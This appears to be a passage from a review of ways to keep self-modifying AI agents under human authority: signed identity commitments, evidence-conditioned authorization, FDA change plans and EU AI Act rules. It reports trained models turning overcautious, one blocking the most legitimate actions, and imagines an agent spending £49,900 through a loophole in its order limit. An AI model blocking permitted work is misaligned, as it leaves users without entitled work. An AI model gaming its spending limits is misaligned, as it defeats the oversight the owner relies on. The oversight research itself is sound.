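Qin and colleagues compare their design with six kinds of mechanism already in use or under development:

| Mechanism | What it attaches to | What it provides | Where it fails once the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers and activity logs | a registered name | visibility, and a way to trace incidents | the name outlasts the agent it described |
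| Delegated credentials | a credential | limited permissions that the owner can revoke | new abilities never prompt a new decision |
| Provenance, signed updates and attestation | a build or file | proof of origin and of the machine's state | the agent is no longer the file that someone attested |
| Guardrails | a fixed set of rules | safer behaviour from moment to moment | the rules don't follow changes in authority |
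| Repeated attestation and privilege control | the agent's current condition | fresh evidence, and checks on new privileges | nothing ties today's agent to yesterday's |
| Operating-system isolation | a running process | rough limits on what the program can reach | the system can't see what an action means |

The comparison takes the mechanisms one at a time, which favours a proposal that combines several of them. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the individual mechanisms are old. Some privilege-control systems already narrow an agent's permissions automatically and require a person's approval to widen them. The proposal is new in that the signature that widens the agent's authority also changes its public identity. A parts dealer who had saved the old digest would notice that Dogwood's agent now had different powers.

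Training the agent to respect its limits would be simpler than building a monitor. Qin and colleagues tried this with three small open models, using 14 scenarios. They taught each model a rule about what to refuse and compared it with a control version trained on a scrambled rule with no usable content. On new cases, the two versions differed little or not at all. The models seemed to have become more cautious in general without learning the operator's particular rule. A Mistral model broke the rule least often but also blocked the most legitimate actions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose sensibly with or without being taught the rule, so their good choices came from their makers' training and not from the operator. These results support keeping the final decision outside the model, though fourteen scenarios are too few to show that training can never work.

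Qin and colleagues also disclose that they built AEROS, the research system they use as their working example, and ask readers to take that into account. AEROS implements all the kinds of change described above, but the monitor's test results come from separate software. Nobody has yet compared the same agent over its whole working life with and without these controls, so how much the design reduces performance is unknown.

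### Objections to the commitment

An agent can keep its digest while almost everything else about it changes. Dogwood's agent could become rude to customers and always choose the most expensive permitted pump, and it would still count as the individual that the manager approved in the spring. Qin and colleagues answer that operators deploy learning robots because they want them to change, and that the digest is a claim about authority. They would keep behavioural tests to detect unwanted drift. This answer is consistent, but it makes the identity claim much narrower than the word "identity" suggests. The manager would learn that the autumn agent has the same permissions as the spring one. To find out whether it still does the job well, the manager would have to read the log and test the agent.

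The design also moves much of the trust to the operator. A thief with the manager's key could sign any extension of the agent's powers. Dogwood could reduce that risk by requiring several keys and replacing stolen ones, as The Update Framework does. Keeping the manager attentive is harder, because a manager asked for 20 signatures a day will probably start signing without reading. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter signature for routine extensions within a range approved in advance, so that the manager can concentrate on unusual ones. They have not yet worked out how many requests a person can properly consider or who should supervise the operator. If a reckless manager signed away every limit, the log would record it but not prevent it.

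The contract may also be too tight for the agent to do useful work, or so loose that the agent never needs to ask. Dogwood's contract is too loose because it limits each order to £500 but sets no monthly total, so the agent could spend £49,900 on a hundred orders of £499 without breaking it. Qin and colleagues reply that their design at least moves the problem into a document that people can read and renegotiate. That is an advantage over limits hidden in the weights, but Dogwood benefits only if someone notices the missing total before the agent does.

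### Authority that depends on current evidence

Under the commitment, learning never reduces an agent's authority. Shajari (November 2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues instead that an agent's authority should depend on evidence about the agent as it is now. After a relevant change, someone must reassess how much authority the evidence supports.

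The argument relies on a distinction between valid evidence and applicable evidence. A test report *e* counts at time *t* only if it is both:

Usable(*e*, *t*) = Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose someone tests version 17 of an agent's harness, the software that manages its prompts, tools and memory. The agent then learns and rewrites the harness as version 18. The report on version 17 is still valid, since it is genuine and hasn't expired, but it may no longer apply because the system it describes has changed.

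The owner still sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, much like the ceiling in Dogwood's contract. The evidence decides how much of that authority the agent can use today, and no amount of evidence can raise it above the ceiling. After Dogwood retrains its model, Shajari's scheme would allow several responses:

- Dogwood lets the agent recommend orders but not place them until it passes new tests.
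- The agent goes on booking repairs, because the evidence for that task still applies, but loses its authority to order parts.
- The agent keeps all its authority, because the original tests explicitly covered weekly retraining on job records and Dogwood's policy accepts them.

An agent's authority can also shrink when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owner tested it in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, those tests no longer apply, and the agent may need a person's approval for each trade until they apply again.

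A reduction in the agent's authority has to apply to actions that are already waiting. Shajari gives each state of that authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose the agent gets permission for a £400 order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue overnight. While it waits, Dogwood retrains the model and limits it to £200 until it passes new tests. This change starts epoch 42. In the morning, the ordering system rejects the order because its epoch is out of date. The agent can apply again, but under the new limit.

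Shajari treats the two approaches as complementary, and describes Qin and colleagues' approach as confinement that learning can't undo. Dogwood could use the signed commitment to set the upper limit on an agent's authority, and current evidence to set the actual level below that limit. This would partly answer the objection about the agent's character. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tests run before such training would be poor grounds for leaving the model's authority unchanged, even if its permissions were the same.

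The scheme needs someone to say in advance which changes affect which tests, and it can miss a change that nobody listed. It would also make frequent learning harder. If Dogwood retrained every night, it would have to test the agent every morning, accept reduced authority or rely on tests that covered the whole series of updates. So far Shajari has tested a prototype only for trading, with a simulated broker, and doesn't claim that the results carry over to other fields.

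### Changes that regulators approve in advance

US and EU rules already deal with systems that change after release, by letting the maker describe some of the changes beforehand. Qin and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that regulators have no concept of identity for a system that rewrites itself and must pretend that it does not change.

The maker of an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and the changes' likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission for each one. For example, a company might plan to retrain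 its scan-reading software every three months and release a new version only if it missed no more tumours than the last.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) reported the release of a final version of this guidance on 4 December 2024, and the FDA issued another in August 2025. The later version covers the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes to the US market. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

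The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Such a system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new one after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

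CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The four approaches divide up change as follows:

| Approach | Settled in advance | Needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Governable individual | the agent's purpose and limits | any widening of those limits |
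| Shajari's scheme | the ceiling and the policy for evidence | how much authority remains after a relevant change |
| FDA plan | specific changes and how to validate them | changes outside the plan that require a submission |
| EU AI Act | changes covered by the first assessment | unforeseen changes that affect compliance or purpose |

The EU rule is not yet in force for most purposes because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is subject to the requirements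 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This wording is less suited to a system that changes a little every day by learning than to one that engineers redesign.

Ordering pumps isn't one of the listed uses, so these requirements probably wouldn't apply to Dogwood's agent. They would apply if Dogwood had the agent rank applicants for repair jobs, and Dogwood would then take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. Under a signed commitment, that new use would be a change of mandate and would need the manager's signature.

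Other cases are harder to classify, such as when a vendor replaces the model inside a recruitment system with a newer one. CERRE thinks the classification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such questions. Providers choose how broadly to write the first assessment, so they have a reason to include as many possible changes as they can. A very broad assessment would have the same weakness as a contract that is too loose.

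It may not be possible to predict how a learning system will behave. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) report that they know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A plan like the FDA's partly avoids this difficulty, because the maker can commit to testing each update instead of predicting its result. The plan's success then depends on whether the tests cover whatever the update changes.

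A planned change can also cause problems in a system that the plan doesn't cover. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses those scores to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system on data from newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system's alarms may get worse, even though nobody has changed that system and its own assessment is still valid.
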